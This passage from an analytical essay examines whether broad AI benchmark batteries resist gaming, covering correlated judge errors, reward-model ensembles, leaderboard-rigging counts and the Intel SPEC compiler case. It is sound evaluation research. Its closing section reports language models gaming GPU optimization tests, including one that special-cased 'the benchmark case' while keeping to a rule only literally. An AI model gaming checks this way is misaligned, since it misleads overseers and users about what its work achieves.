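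*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower average correlation of 0.21, at which ten judges provide as much information as 3.5 independent ones. It also found that differences in model family, prompt style and training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), juries that used a single Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 or more. Better judges may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

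These correlations come from judges who all graded the same items. Benchmarks contain different questions, so their errors could well be less correlated. The 0.3 in the worked example is illustrative and was not measured on any battery.

Benchmarks can also share an error because they test only what is practical to test. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks covering 11 concepts, from reasoning to bias. They left out any benchmark that needed human graders or more than one exchange with the model. These were sensible ways to limit costs, but they left only self-contained tasks that a computer can score. If a model is good at short exchanges but does poorly on week-long projects, its scores on all 56 benchmarks will overstate its usefulness to a customer with such projects. The composite indices have started to address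 this. Artificial Analysis, for example, has added long simulated business projects.

Desai and colleagues then examined convergent and discriminant validity by comparing how the benchmarks ranked the models. Capability benchmarks for different concepts often agreed as strongly as those for the same concept. Sometimes benchmarks that shared a design feature, such as the scoring format, agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept. Accuracy on BBQ, a test meant to measure social bias, tracked the reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked the other bias benchmarks. Including BBQ in a battery for breadth may therefore add another reasoning test.

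### Shared error looks like ability

Afrin and Shihab prove that we can't estimate ρ from a leaderboard, and so can't calculate how much protection a battery gives, without outside information. Adding any amount to a candidate's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so we can't tell from the scores how much of what the judges agree on is error.

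Leaderboard scores alone can't show how much of a lead comes from general capability. Suppose each score has variance 2 and any two scores have covariance 1.3. General capability could have variance 1, with benchmark-specific parts that have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. It could also have variance 1.3, with uncorrelated specific parts that have variance 0.7. The leaderboard would look the same in both cases. But if a model is selected for its average score on 20 benchmarks, about 75 percent of its lead comes from general capability in the first case and 97 percent in the second.

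This complicates the previous section's evidence for a general factor, because a strong general factor may include shared error. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted six statistical structures to the answers of more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The structure that best predicted held-out answers was essentially the one above, with a general factor plus an independent factor for each benchmark. Letting the benchmark factors correlate made the predictions worse. However, any error common to all six benchmarks would have ended up in the general factor, so this result does not show that ρ is close to zero. Hardy and colleagues also found patterns in the errors that none of the six structures explained.

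An evaluator who wants to separate ability from error shared by all the judges needs a measure with different flaws, such as an exact check of the answers or a held-out benchmark in another format. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in a single measure of this kind looks exactly like shared error, so their correction uses two unrelated measures.

### Averaging reward models

Work on reward models offers the closest thing to a controlled test of averaging. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses to score new responses. Developers use these scores to train a language model, or to choose the best of its many responses. If they optimize too hard for the score, it keeps rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call *overoptimization*. An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, much as a battery averages scores on several benchmarks,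 in the hope that no single flaw will dominate.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. They trained five small reward models on pairs of responses labeled by the larger one, and selected the best of up to 12,500 responses by the small models' combined score. True quality was as much as 30 percent higher than with a single small model. When they made a quarter of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among people, the improvement was as much as 75 percent.

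With the wrong labels, however, selection by the plain mean of the five reward models' scores still eventually lowered true quality. Quality did not fall when selection used the lowest of the five scores or subtracted a penalty for disagreement among them. A battery could use similar rules, but its components differ in difficulty much more than five copies of one reward model do. If the aggregate score were simply a model's lowest component score, the hardest benchmark would usually decide the ranking.

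The five models in that experiment differed only in the random choices made late in training. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether more diversity would help by building some ensembles from models that had differed since the start of training. A larger reward model compared the summaries each method chose with unselected ones. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3 percent of these comparisons on average. Those chosen by ensembles with only late differences won 87.3 percent, and those chosen by ensembles with early differences won 90 percent.

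Even in the more diverse ensembles, the reward models shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to score well with an ensemble, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about half. In the human preference data, lists made up about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so people had shown no particular preference for them. Summarizers trained for quality wrote summaries twice as long and copied more from the source, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. All the reward models scored each of these changes as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes responses far from the data the reward models were trained on, where the models all make the same mistake.

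A more recent experiment by Afrin and Shihab points the same way. They took five automated judges and had every possible panel of them choose among up to 32 answers that a very small model had written to grade-school mathematics problems. The full panel picked a correct answer for 10.0 percent of the test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than a single judge on average. It also overstated the quality of its chosen answers by less, and this reduction was almost four times as large as the gain in quality. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges was clearly better than the plain mean at finding correct answers. The small model rarely solved the problems, so these figures may not carry over to stronger models.

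If batteries behave like ensembles of reward models, averaging makes scores more accurate and choices based on them somewhat better, but it doesn't remove errors that all the benchmarks share. Batteries may do better than ensembles because their designers choose benchmarks that differ, whereas the reward models in each ensemble were all meant to measure the same thing.

### Whether targeted gains stay local

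The variance formula applies when a developer only chooses among finished versions. When a developer trains toward a benchmark, the reliability of the mean depends on where else the gains appear.

Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model in the same way, except that conversations from Chatbot Arena made up 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, the win rate against Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5 to 42.7 and then 49.9 percent as the share of Arena data increased. On MMLU, which played no part in the training, the scores were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent. If ArenaHard were one of 20 components and the other 19 did not change, its 26-point gain would add 1.3 points to the mean.

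LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an automated judge, so the experiment does not show what would happen with human voters. This matters little for a battery, since many of its components are also fixed sets with automated judges. A bigger limitation is that the only other benchmark was MMLU, which tests subjects like chemistry and law that a model is unlikely to learn much about from conversations. The gain could still have carried over to other judged benchmarks, either because the model improved at conversation or because its answers better fit the judges' scoring.

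An older experiment, from *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), covers more benchmarks. They further trained four models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, using either only the training set that comes with MMLU or the training sets of all 16 benchmarks in the study. Neither version included test questions. The results for the largest model, LLaMA-2 7B, were as follows.

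| Scores of LLaMA-2 7B | Before | MMLU training set | All training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.0 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| C3, a Chinese reading test | 37.7 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Mean of the other 14 | 42.6 | 40.0 | 57.9 |
| Mean of all 16 | 42.3 | 43.1 | 58.8 |

The results of training for MMLU alone support the first half of premise 2. The MMLU score rose by almost 9 points, but the overall mean rose by less than 1, partly because the training lowered scores on some other benchmarks. For example, the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, dropped from 13.0 to 2.4.

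Training on MMLU's training set also doubled the score on C3, which is multiple-choice like MMLU but in Chinese, although the training set is in English and the model had seen little Chinese. The same training cut the score on CoQA, an English reading test with free-form answers, from 25.9 to zero. Most likely, the model learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which helped on C3 and hurt on CoQA. A battery of multiple-choice tests could therefore be quite vulnerable to this kind of training, even if it covers many subjects and languages.

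The results of training on all 16 sets contradict the second half of the premise, at least for this model. Every score rose, and the gain on MMLU was as large as when the model had trained for MMLU alone. Among the other three models, the mean rose by about 12 points for OpenLLaMA 3B and 7 points for GPT-Neo 1.3B, but by only 0.2 points for phi-1.5, which gained on some benchmarks and had large losses on others. Its GSM8K score fell by almost half even though the mix included GSM8K's training set. Gains on different benchmarks can therefore interfere with each other, but for three of the four models they mostly added up.

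Zhou and colleagues also tested the models on three tasks they had not been trained for. LLaMA-2's score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, fell from 26.8 to 8.5, and its scores on a summarization task and a word-prediction task fell too. A customer who relied on the 16-benchmark mean would have thought the model was much better and missed that it had become worse at writing code. The losses may be smaller in practice, because these were small models trained only on benchmark data. A developer who mixed the same data into ordinary training would probably see smaller losses on other tasks, which would make the targeting harder to notice.

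## How many benchmarks a developer must train on to top a leaderboard

If gains on separate benchmarks mostly add up, a developer can rig a battery by training on enough of its components. The number needed depends on the aggregation rule. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates this number for every model on two real leaderboards under four rules. For a typical model, it ranged from about a quarter of the components to almost all.

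### Components as voters

Gordienko and colleagues treat a leaderboard as an election. Each component is a voter, each model is a candidate, and a component's ranking of the models is its ballot. Training a model on a component is like bribing that voter to move the model up the ballot while leaving the other candidates in the same order. Social choice theorists, who study voting rules, call this *shift bribery*. In the version that fits benchmarks, a bribe costs the same however far the candidate moves, so the briber might as well move the candidate to first place.

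Before this paper, *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed ranking models with voting rules, as in an election, partly out of concern that mean scores may have created an illusion of progress. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that no reasonable voting rule for three or more candidates is immune to manipulation, so the practical question is how hard a rule is to manipulate.

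Gordienko and colleagues measure this with *instance-level robustness*, the smallest number of a leaderboard's components on which a developer must train a target model to bring it to first place or a tie for first. The number is specific to the target model and to the leaderboard's components, competing models and scores. It is zero for a model already in first place.

### The four rules on a small battery

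Suppose two models are tested on a battery of five benchmarks. The rival scores 70 on each benchmark, and the target scores 60. Training the target on a benchmark raises the target's score on it to 100 and changes no other scores.

Under the mean, the target is 10 points behind, so it has to make up 5 × 10 = 50 points. Each benchmark offers a gain of 40. Training on one benchmark brings the target's mean to 68, which isn't enough, and training on two brings it to 76. In general, the developer starts with the component on which the target could gain the most and works down until the gains add up to the gap in means times the number of components. In this example the developer needs about 10/40, or a quarter, of the battery. With 100 such benchmarks, it would have to train on 25. Adding similar components therefore increases the work but not the share of the battery that the developer has to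 target.

Under the median, the rival's aggregate score is 70, and the target's reaches 70 once three of its five scores do, so the developer must train on three benchmarks. The 30 points by which each new score exceeds 70 no longer make up for low scores elsewhere, as they did under the mean.

Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it matches or beats each rival, taken separately, on at least half of the components. The developer again needs to train on three benchmarks. If training on a component always produces the top score on it, a developer never needs to train on more than half of the components, rounded up, to come first under either the median or pairwise majority.

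A model's mean win rate is the share of models it matches or beats on each benchmark, averaged over all the benchmarks. Gordienko and colleagues include the model itself in the count, so with two models the winner on a benchmark gets 1 and the loser gets 1/2. After training on two benchmarks, the target has a mean win rate of 0.7 and the rival has 0.8. Training on a third raises the target to 0.8 and lowers the rival to 0.7, so the developer again needs to train on three benchmarks to take the lead.

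### Why rivals make mean win rate harder to rig

If four more models join the leaderboard, scoring 62, 64, 66 and 68 on every benchmark, the model that scores 70 still leads. The developer still has to train on two benchmarks to top the leaderboard under the mean, and on three under the median or pairwise majority. Under mean win rate, the developer now has to train on all five benchmarks.

After training on four benchmarks, the target ranks first on those and last of six on the fifth, so its mean win rate is (4 × 1 + 1/6)/5, or 0.83. The old leader drops to second on the four but is still first on the fifth, so its mean win rate is (4 × 5/6 + 1)/5, or 0.87. The target's huge margins on four benchmarks can't make up for coming last on the fifth. The extra rivals matter because they score between the target and the leader. If they all scored below 60, training on three benchmarks would still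 be enough.

HELM Long Context, a leaderboard from September 2025, shows the same effect with real scores. It tests models on very long documents and conversations. Stanford CRFM (2025), the research center that runs HELM, ranked 11 models by their mean score on five components. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came first with 0.588, and Palmyra X5, from the company Writer, came fourth with 0.525. Palmyra X5 scored highest, though only 0.256, on MRCR, a component that tests whether a model can find the right one of several similar passages in a long conversation.

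If Writer had trained Palmyra X5 to a perfect score on MRCR alone, the model's mean score would have risen to about 0.67, well ahead of GPT-4.1. The same training would not have raised its mean win rate, because it was already first on MRCR. To top the leaderboard by mean win rate, it would have needed first place on two other tests, such as the summarization test and one of the question-answering tests. That is harder, but two out of five tests is still not many. Mean win rate also would not have rewarded Palmyra X5 for a real improvement at finding passages.

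### What NP-hardness protects against

Under the mean, a developer can find the set of components that takes the least effort to train on by sorting a list. Under mean win rate, the target has to overtake every rival, and a component that helps against one rival may do little against another. Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding the set that takes the least effort is then *NP-hard*. Roughly, this means it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case in a reasonable time. Their proof uses an earlier result about bribery under the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot. When there are no ties, the Borda count produces the same ranking as mean win rate.

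NP-hardness provides little protection in practice, because it describes the worst cases as problems get larger, and batteries are small. A battery with nine components has only 512 possible sets to train on, so a developer could check them all. For larger batteries, Gordienko and colleagues found exact answers with standard optimization software. The calculations for every model on both leaderboards, including the statistical tests, took at most two hours on a laptop. A developer could also settle for an approximation. If all components cost the same and there are no ties, a fast method never selects more than 1.5 times the minimum number plus one.

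NP-hardness also has little to do with how much training the plan requires. Under pairwise majority, choosing the best set of components to train on is also NP-hard in general, yet training on any half of them is enough to top the leaderboard. A developer who can train on the whole battery does not need to plan.

### Results on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard

For the first leaderboard, Gordienko and colleagues used HELM's results for 22 models on MMLU, with each of the 57 subjects as a component. For the second, they used the Open LLM Leaderboard's results for 4,507 models on 24 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks. They took each model in turn as the target and assumed that training the target on a component would raise its score on that component to 100 percent.

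| Aggregation rule | MMLU: subjects needed by the median model | MMLU: models needing five or fewer | BIG-Bench Hard: tasks needed by the median model | BIG-Bench Hard: models needing five or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 14% | 13 (54%) | 0.98% |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 9% | 12 (50%) | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 5% | 12 (50%) | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 5% | 22 (92%) | 0.49% |

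Mean win rate was the hardest rule to rig for the typical model on both leaderboards. Pairwise majority required training on 29 of 57 benchmarks on one leaderboard and 12 of 24 on the other. This is half of the benchmarks, rounded up, which is the most this rule can require. The median also reached its maximum on BIG-Bench Hard.

The shares of models that need five or fewer components include the leader, which needs none. On MMLU, 5 percent is one model out of 22, so under pairwise majority and mean win rate, no other model could reach the top with five subjects. Under the mean, two others could. These counts are small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean's 14 percent runs from 0 to 32 percent. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shares are small because the leaderboard has thousands of models and most are far from the top, but 0.98 percent is still 44 models. With ten tasks, 19.3 percent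 of models could reach the top under the mean, compared with 3.4 percent under mean win rate.

Developers whose models are already near the top are a greater concern than those with typical models, because they have more to gain from rigging and a smaller gap to close. Among the quarter of models with the highest mean scores, the median number of MMLU subjects a developer must train on to take first place falls from 16 to 6.5 when the leaderboard ranks by mean score, and from 44.5 to 21 when it ranks by mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the median falls from 13 tasks to 9 under mean score and from 22 to 18 under mean win rate.

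Even the figure of 18 may be partly due to crowding. Many models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are variants uploaded from the same account, and a group of near-identical models just below the leader makes mean win rate harder to rig, as the four extra rivals did in the example. Gordienko and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the best model from each account, which left 718 models. Among the top quarter, the median was 7 tasks under the mean and 13 under mean win rate. Mean win rate still required almost twice as many tasks, but 13 is only just over half of the battery.

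### How the assumptions affect the count

Assuming perfect scores after training makes rigging look easier than it is, especially under the mean. If training lifts a score to 75 instead of 100 in the example with two models, the target gains 15 points per benchmark and needs four benchmarks to make up 50 points. The other three rules still require three benchmarks, because 75 still beats the rival's 70. When training produces only modest gains, the mean can therefore be the hardest of the four rules to rig.

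Perfect scores are plausible if a developer trains on the test questions, but much less plausible if it trains on similar material. When Zhou and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 on MMLU's training set, its MMLU score rose by only about 9 points. The table's ranking of the four rules may therefore hold when developers train on leaked test questions but not when they train on similar material, which is harder to prevent.

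Gordienko and colleagues also assume that training on some benchmarks leaves scores on all the others unchanged. They point out that this favors the developer, since real training can hurt performance elsewhere, as it did for LLaMA-2. If training on two benchmarks in the example lowered the target's score by more than 10 points on each of the other three, two would no longer be enough under the mean.

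However, the assumption also rules out gains that spread from one test to another, like LLaMA-2's on the Chinese multiple-choice test, so it can make the developer's task look harder than it is. MMLU's 57 subjects are all multiple-choice and several overlap in content, so a developer who trained on 20 of them would probably raise scores on many of the other 37. A briber would have to pay each human voter separately, but one round of training could affect a whole group of similar components. The figure of 44.5 subjects could therefore be much too high for a real developer.

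The last assumption is that rivals don't train on the benchmarks too. If the rival in the example also trains on two benchmarks, its mean rises from 70 to 82, and the developer must train on three benchmarks instead of two to take first place. A developer preparing a release must also guess the scores of models that don't exist yet. This competition raises the number of benchmarks needed for first place, but it hardly helps customers. If every developer trains on every benchmark, all the scores approach 100 and the leaderboard no longer distinguishes good models from bad ones.

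### Effort and expense

A high count means that rigging a leaderboard takes a lot of effort, but the effort may still be worthwhile. The main analysis treats all components as equally hard to target, so it can't distinguish one that takes an afternoon from one that takes a year. Gordienko and colleagues also tried weighting each component by its number of test questions. By that measure, the typical target model had to train on 60 percent of MMLU when models were ranked by mean win rate and 16 percent when they were ranked by mean score. They note that the number of test questions doesn't measure the effort of training on a component either.

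Suppose the data for each BIG-Bench Hard task costs $100,000. Switching from the mean to mean win rate would raise the typical cost of topping the leaderboard from $1.3 million to $2.2 million. That might deter a hobbyist, but not a laboratory that would otherwise have to spend $100 million on improving its model in general. Premise 3 depends on how these two costs compare, so evaluating it requires an estimate of the cost of general improvement as well as a count of components. The cost of targeting the benchmarks could also be much lower if the developer can use one set of data for many components, as the next section discusses.

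Gordienko and colleagues suggest that a developer who trains on more benchmarks is also more likely to be caught, since contamination tests look for traces of particular datasets. This applies mainly to training on the test questions themselves. Contamination tests would detect less if the developer had only written similar questions to train on.

### What mean win rate costs

The main drawback of mean win rate is that the order of two models can depend on a third. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with three models and nine tasks. Four tasks rank the models A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Across all head-to-head comparisons, A and B are tied with 10 wins each. Adding a fourth model, D, that ranks just below B on every task gives B nine more wins but A only six, so B moves ahead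 of A even though neither has changed.

D behaves exactly like a slightly worse version of B. B's developer could therefore have broken the tie by entering a second, weaker model, without training on any component. Gordienko and colleagues keep the set of models fixed, so their count doesn't include this kind of rigging. Such rigging would be easiest on a leaderboard that lets anyone upload as many models as they like.

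Pairwise majority avoids the problem, since it compares A and B without reference to D. But in the same example, A beats B on six of the nine tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five, so the ranking is circular and no model comes first. Both leaderboards that Gordienko and colleagues studied did have a model that beat every other head-to-head.

Rules that use only rankings cannot entirely avoid such problems. Zhang and Hardt adapt the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections. Suppose there are at least three tasks and three models, and a rule must work for every possible set of rankings, put A above B whenever every task does, and not let a single task dictate the result. Then the order of two models must sometimes depend on a third. Real rankings may be regular enough to avoid this. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) examines one such pattern, in which the models can be arranged in a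 line so that each metric's rankings peak at one point and get progressively lower in either direction.

Zhang and Hardt also measured how unstable real rankings are. For 11 leaderboards that use mean win rate, including three from HELM, they ranked only the top fifth of the models. They then searched for the set of weaker models whose inclusion would change that ranking most. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one top model could move by half the length of the ranking or more. Leaderboards on which the order of the models varied more from task to task tended to be less stable, with a correlation of 0.61.

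Averages have a similar weakness. Zhang and Hardt took seven batteries that rank models by mean score and replaced some of the correct answers in each component with random ones. This narrows the gaps between the models' scores on a component without changing their expected order, so the component has less influence on the mean. The more a battery's components differed in how they ranked the models, the less stable its overall ranking was, with a correlation of 0.96. GLUE's components ranked the models similarly, and the most damaging mixture of random answers reversed 11 percent of the pairs of models in its overall ranking. The figure was 54 percent for the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose components differed much more.

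Those figures are for an extreme case, since the procedure could randomize up to 99 percent of a component's answers, which nearly removes it from the battery. When at least half of the answers had to stay unchanged, the figure for the Open LLM Leaderboard dropped to 13 percent. The experiment is perhaps best understood as a test of how much the ranking depends on the components' weights, which a later section covers. But using breadth to prevent gaming involves an awkward trade-off. Components that rank the models alike make a battery stable but add little to a single benchmark, while very different components can produce a ranking that depends on arbitrary choices.

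HELM has used both kinds of rule. According to Gordienko and colleagues, it originally adopted mean win rate because its components use different metrics, and averaging scores on different scales is problematic. In 2025, a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, switched to mean scores because mean win rate depends on which models are compared and treats a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 30. Later leaderboards, including HELM Long Context and the one in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), also reported mean scores.

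After HELM switched from mean win rate to mean scores, tests with wider score ranges again had more influence on the ranking. On HELM Long Context, scores ran from 0.11 to 0.176 on the summarization test and from 0.56 to 0.88 on one of the question-answering tests, so the gap between the best and worst models on the question-answering test affected the mean almost five times as much. HELM is unlikely to revisit the choice, because its *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new features and new evaluations on its leaderboards from June 2026. The Intelligence Index also uses a weighted average, so a developer can still make up for several mediocre results with one very large gain. Neither of HELM's reasons for abandoning mean win rate concerned gaming, and Gordienko and colleagues argue that evaluators should also consider robustness to rigging when they choose a rule.

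## Targeting every component at once

The main counterargument to broad batteries is that a developer with enough money can train on every component, not just the cheapest few. Evaluators publish the list of components, and a developer can raise its score on any of them by training for it. Separate teams can do this work at the same time, or AI systems can automate much of it. A developer can therefore reach a high aggregate score with a collection of narrow skills, so the score is no evidence of general capability.

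Developers know the components of the prominent batteries. Even when the questions are secret, developers can train on similar tasks, such as other simulated business projects.

Whether a developer can target every component is less certain. When Zhou and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 on the training sets of 16 benchmarks, all 16 scores rose. Long business projects may offer fewer shortcuts, so the developer might have to make its model better at them to raise the score. But the counterargument holds even if the gains are real, because a system that is good at the nine things a battery tests and useless at everything else has a high aggregate score and little general capability. The developer also doesn't need to succeed on every component. If 18 of 20 scores rise by 20 points and the other 2 don't change, the mean rises by 18.

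Dividing the work among teams saves time but not money. Gains can also interfere with each other inside one model, as they did in phi-1.5, which Zhou and colleagues also trained. A developer can avoid this by keeping the skills in separate models.

### A switch and a set of specialists

Suppose a developer builds ten programs, one for each component of a battery, and puts a switch in front of them that identifies which benchmark each question comes from and sends it to the right program. Each program handles only its own subject, so the law program can't add. Training one program leaves the others unchanged, as Gordienko and colleagues assumed when they counted the components a developer must train on. If each program scores 95 on its own benchmark, the battery's mean score is 95.

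Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, describes a smaller version of this trick, known as the "big switch", in which a system recognizes the problem it faces and uses a hardwired solution. The big switch works when a benchmark contains few problems. To prevent this, Hernández-Orallo suggests making the set of problems very large, generating problems automatically, or keeping them secret until the test.

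Even without a literal switch, researchers build what they learn from a benchmark's problems into their systems. Hernández-Orallo concludes that in a way such benchmarks "actually evaluate the researchers, not their systems." The ten specialists are evidence that their developer can solve many kinds of problem, but the customer receives only the specialists.

An AI system that can quickly build a good specialist for any new benchmark comes close to being general by Chollet's definition, which is about learning new tasks efficiently. A customer with access to that system has a general tool, but the battery gives it the same score as a product that contains only the switch and the ten specialists, which is not general.

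Hernández-Orallo distinguishes *task-oriented* evaluation, which measures how well a system does particular tasks, from *ability-oriented* evaluation, which measures what it can do or learn to do across a range of tasks, including ones it was not prepared for. Spatial ability, for example, is necessary but not sufficient for driving a car. A specialist driving program might pass a driving test and be unable to read a floor plan. Task-oriented evaluation suits specialized systems, but general systems need ability-oriented evaluation. *Just aware enough* (2026) restates the argument and adds that knowing a system's abilities helps predict how it will behave outside controlled conditions.

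A battery's mean score measures performance on its tasks, though people often interpret it as a measure of ability. Relabeling the components as ability tests wouldn't stop anyone from targeting them. Hernández-Orallo's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* lists 14 abilities. If evaluators measured each ability with one fixed, public test, a developer could build a specialized system for each.

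### From 10 components to 10,000

If every component needs its own specialist at $100,000 each, covering 10 components costs $1 million and covering 10,000 costs $1 billion. If the 10,000 components fall into 200 kinds, and each kind needs only one specialist, the cost drops to $20 million. The number of different kinds of task therefore matters more than the number of benchmarks.

A longer list also creates more possible combinations. Many jobs need two skills in succession, such as reading a contract and then writing software that follows its terms. Ten specialists make 90 ordered pairs, and 10,000 make about 100 million. A switch that sends each job to a single specialist can't do these combined jobs unless the developer has built a specialist for each pair. The developer could let the specialists call one another, but the system would then have to plan which ones to use and in what order.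 A system that planned well for unfamiliar jobs would have a general skill.

Whether a large enough collection of specialists would count as general depends on the definition. Suppose each specialist scores 95 on its own kind of task and zero on everything else. If 10 specialists cover 5 percent of a customer's work, the system averages 4.75 across all of that work. If 10,000 specialists cover 70 percent, it averages 66.5. The larger collection is much more general if general capability means performance weighted by how much each task matters. Neither collection is general by Chollet's definition, because neither can learn anything, though a customer whose work rarely changes might not care. The mean on the battery is 95 in both cases, so the customer can't tell from the score how much of the work the system can do.

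Adding new tasks of a familiar kind is only a partial solution. In the General Game Playing competition, which began in 2005, entrants receive the rules of each game only when play starts, and the organizers add new games. This makes it hard to prepare a specialist for each game. But Hernández-Orallo pointed out that many good entrants would have been helpless at Atari video games, and that good Atari players would have been helpless in the competition. Both groups could handle new games only within a narrow range.

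### An Intel compiler and SPEC CPU

Computer makers have competed on batteries of benchmarks for decades. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a nonprofit founded in 1988 whose members include hardware and software companies. Its SPEC CPU benchmarks measure how fast a computer runs a set of programs, most of them derived from real applications. SPEC distributes the programs as source code, which testers must translate into machine instructions with a compiler, so the results depend on the compiler as well as the processor.

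SPEC (2023) lists a typical result, for a server that the manufacturer xFusion tested in June 2023 with Intel processors and an Intel compiler. The server ran the ten programs of one SPEC CPU 2017 battery, including a chess program and a video encoder. Each program's score is a ratio that compares the server's speed on that program with a reference machine's. The aggregate score, 385 for this server, is the geometric mean of the ten ratios, or the tenth root of their product.

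In February 2024, SPEC began adding a notice to results that used a particular compiler optimization. SPEC had ruled that the compiler specifically improved the performance of 523.xalancbmk_r, a program that transforms XML documents into other formats, and its counterpart in another of the SPEC CPU 2017 batteries. According to the ruling, the compiler used prior knowledge of SPEC's code and data to make a change with "narrow applicability". SPEC left the affected results in its database but said it would publish no more that used the optimization.

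The notices appear on individual results, so the totals come from press reports. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* gives a total of over 2,500, and Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* gives more than 2,600.

ServeTheHome also compared an affected server with a newer one that had faster processors, almost the same core design, and a version of the compiler without the optimization. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs and slower on xalancbmk. ServeTheHome estimated that the optimization had raised Intel's overall scores by a single-digit percentage. Tom's Hardware cites a 9 percent figure from the website Phoronix.

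If one program accounted for a 9 percent rise in the geometric mean of ten, it must have run 1.09^10, or about 2.4, times as fast. If the xFusion server got the same speedup, its xalancbmk ratio would have been about 255 without the optimization instead of 604, and its aggregate score would have been 353 instead of 385. Speed ratios have no upper limit, so one program can raise the aggregate substantially. Making one program ten times as fast would raise the score by 26 percent. By contrast, a test scored from 0 to 100 can add at most 10 points to the plain mean of ten such tests.

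SPEC already had a rule against preparing separately for each component. Testers may choose different compiler settings for each program for a "peak" result, but must use a common set of optimizations for a "base" result. The xFusion result was a base result, but the common settings didn't prevent the narrow optimization because it was inside the compiler. Requiring developers to enter one AI model for the whole battery has a similar weakness, since a model can learn to respond differently to one benchmark's format.

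The Intel case involved one component, so it doesn't show that a company can target all ten. But it suggests that targeting a single component can be worthwhile even in a broad battery, because a single-digit gain can matter when rival products are close. SPEC's ruling describes what the compiler did but doesn't establish why Intel included the optimization.

However, a large gain on one component doesn't prove targeting. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compared two versions of LLVM, an open-source compiler, on SPEC CPU 2026. With the newer version, a program that runs queries on encrypted data became 63 percent faster on an Intel machine, 90 percent faster on an AMD machine and 129 percent faster on an NVIDIA machine. The NVIDIA gain alone raises the geometric mean of the battery's 14 programs by about 6 percent, close to the whole improvement on that machine. ServeTheHome could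 not identify which compiler change was responsible. Finding out whether the gain was specific to the benchmark would require testing the compiler on other encryption software.

### GPU programs tuned to the test settings

Targeting can also be unintentional. In August 2026, Gallego's *Gaming Without an Attacker* reported an experiment with two batteries of programming tasks for graphics processors (GPUs), one with 10 tasks from scientific computing and the other with 12 from cryptography. For each task, a language model received a working program and tried to make it faster. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

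Each search ran for 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the model proposed a new version, and the test software ran it under a few configurations, such as particular problem sizes. The new version replaced the old one only if it gave correct answers and had a higher score, based on speed. The model then saw the new version's results for every configuration. After the last round, Gallego tested the final program once under a configuration not used in the search.

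In 53 searches, the final program was at least 5 percent faster than the original on the measured configurations. In 16 of those, or 30 percent, the improvement failed to transfer to the held-out configuration. An audit sorted the 16 failures by cause:

- **Gamed (11).** Nine programs had been tuned to the measured configurations while the code for other configurations was neglected. Two others gave wrong answers on the held-out configuration.
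- **Overfit (3).** These programs didn't single out particular configurations, but used a method that suited the measured data and worked less well elsewhere.
- **Benign (2).** The improvement was real but couldn't show up, because the original program was already running at about the hardware's limit on the held-out configuration.

The meaning of the score depends on the cause. In one gamed case, every measured configuration had a parameter d equal to 2, and Claude wrote a fast path for that value, which it called "the benchmark case". The program became 8.1 times as fast on those configurations but 10 percent slower than the original when d was 3. In an overfit case, Gemini made a program 6.9 times as fast on evenly distributed data but only 2 percent faster on heavily skewed data. In a benign case, a 40 percent gain shrank to 1 percent because memory speed was the bottleneck at the held-out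 size.

None of the instructions asked the models to game the tests, and some forbade one way of doing it. The task with the parameter d prohibited writing configuration values into the program as fixed constants. Claude's program complied by reading d while running, but then checked whether it was 2. Gallego concludes that models follow such rules literally while defeating their purpose.

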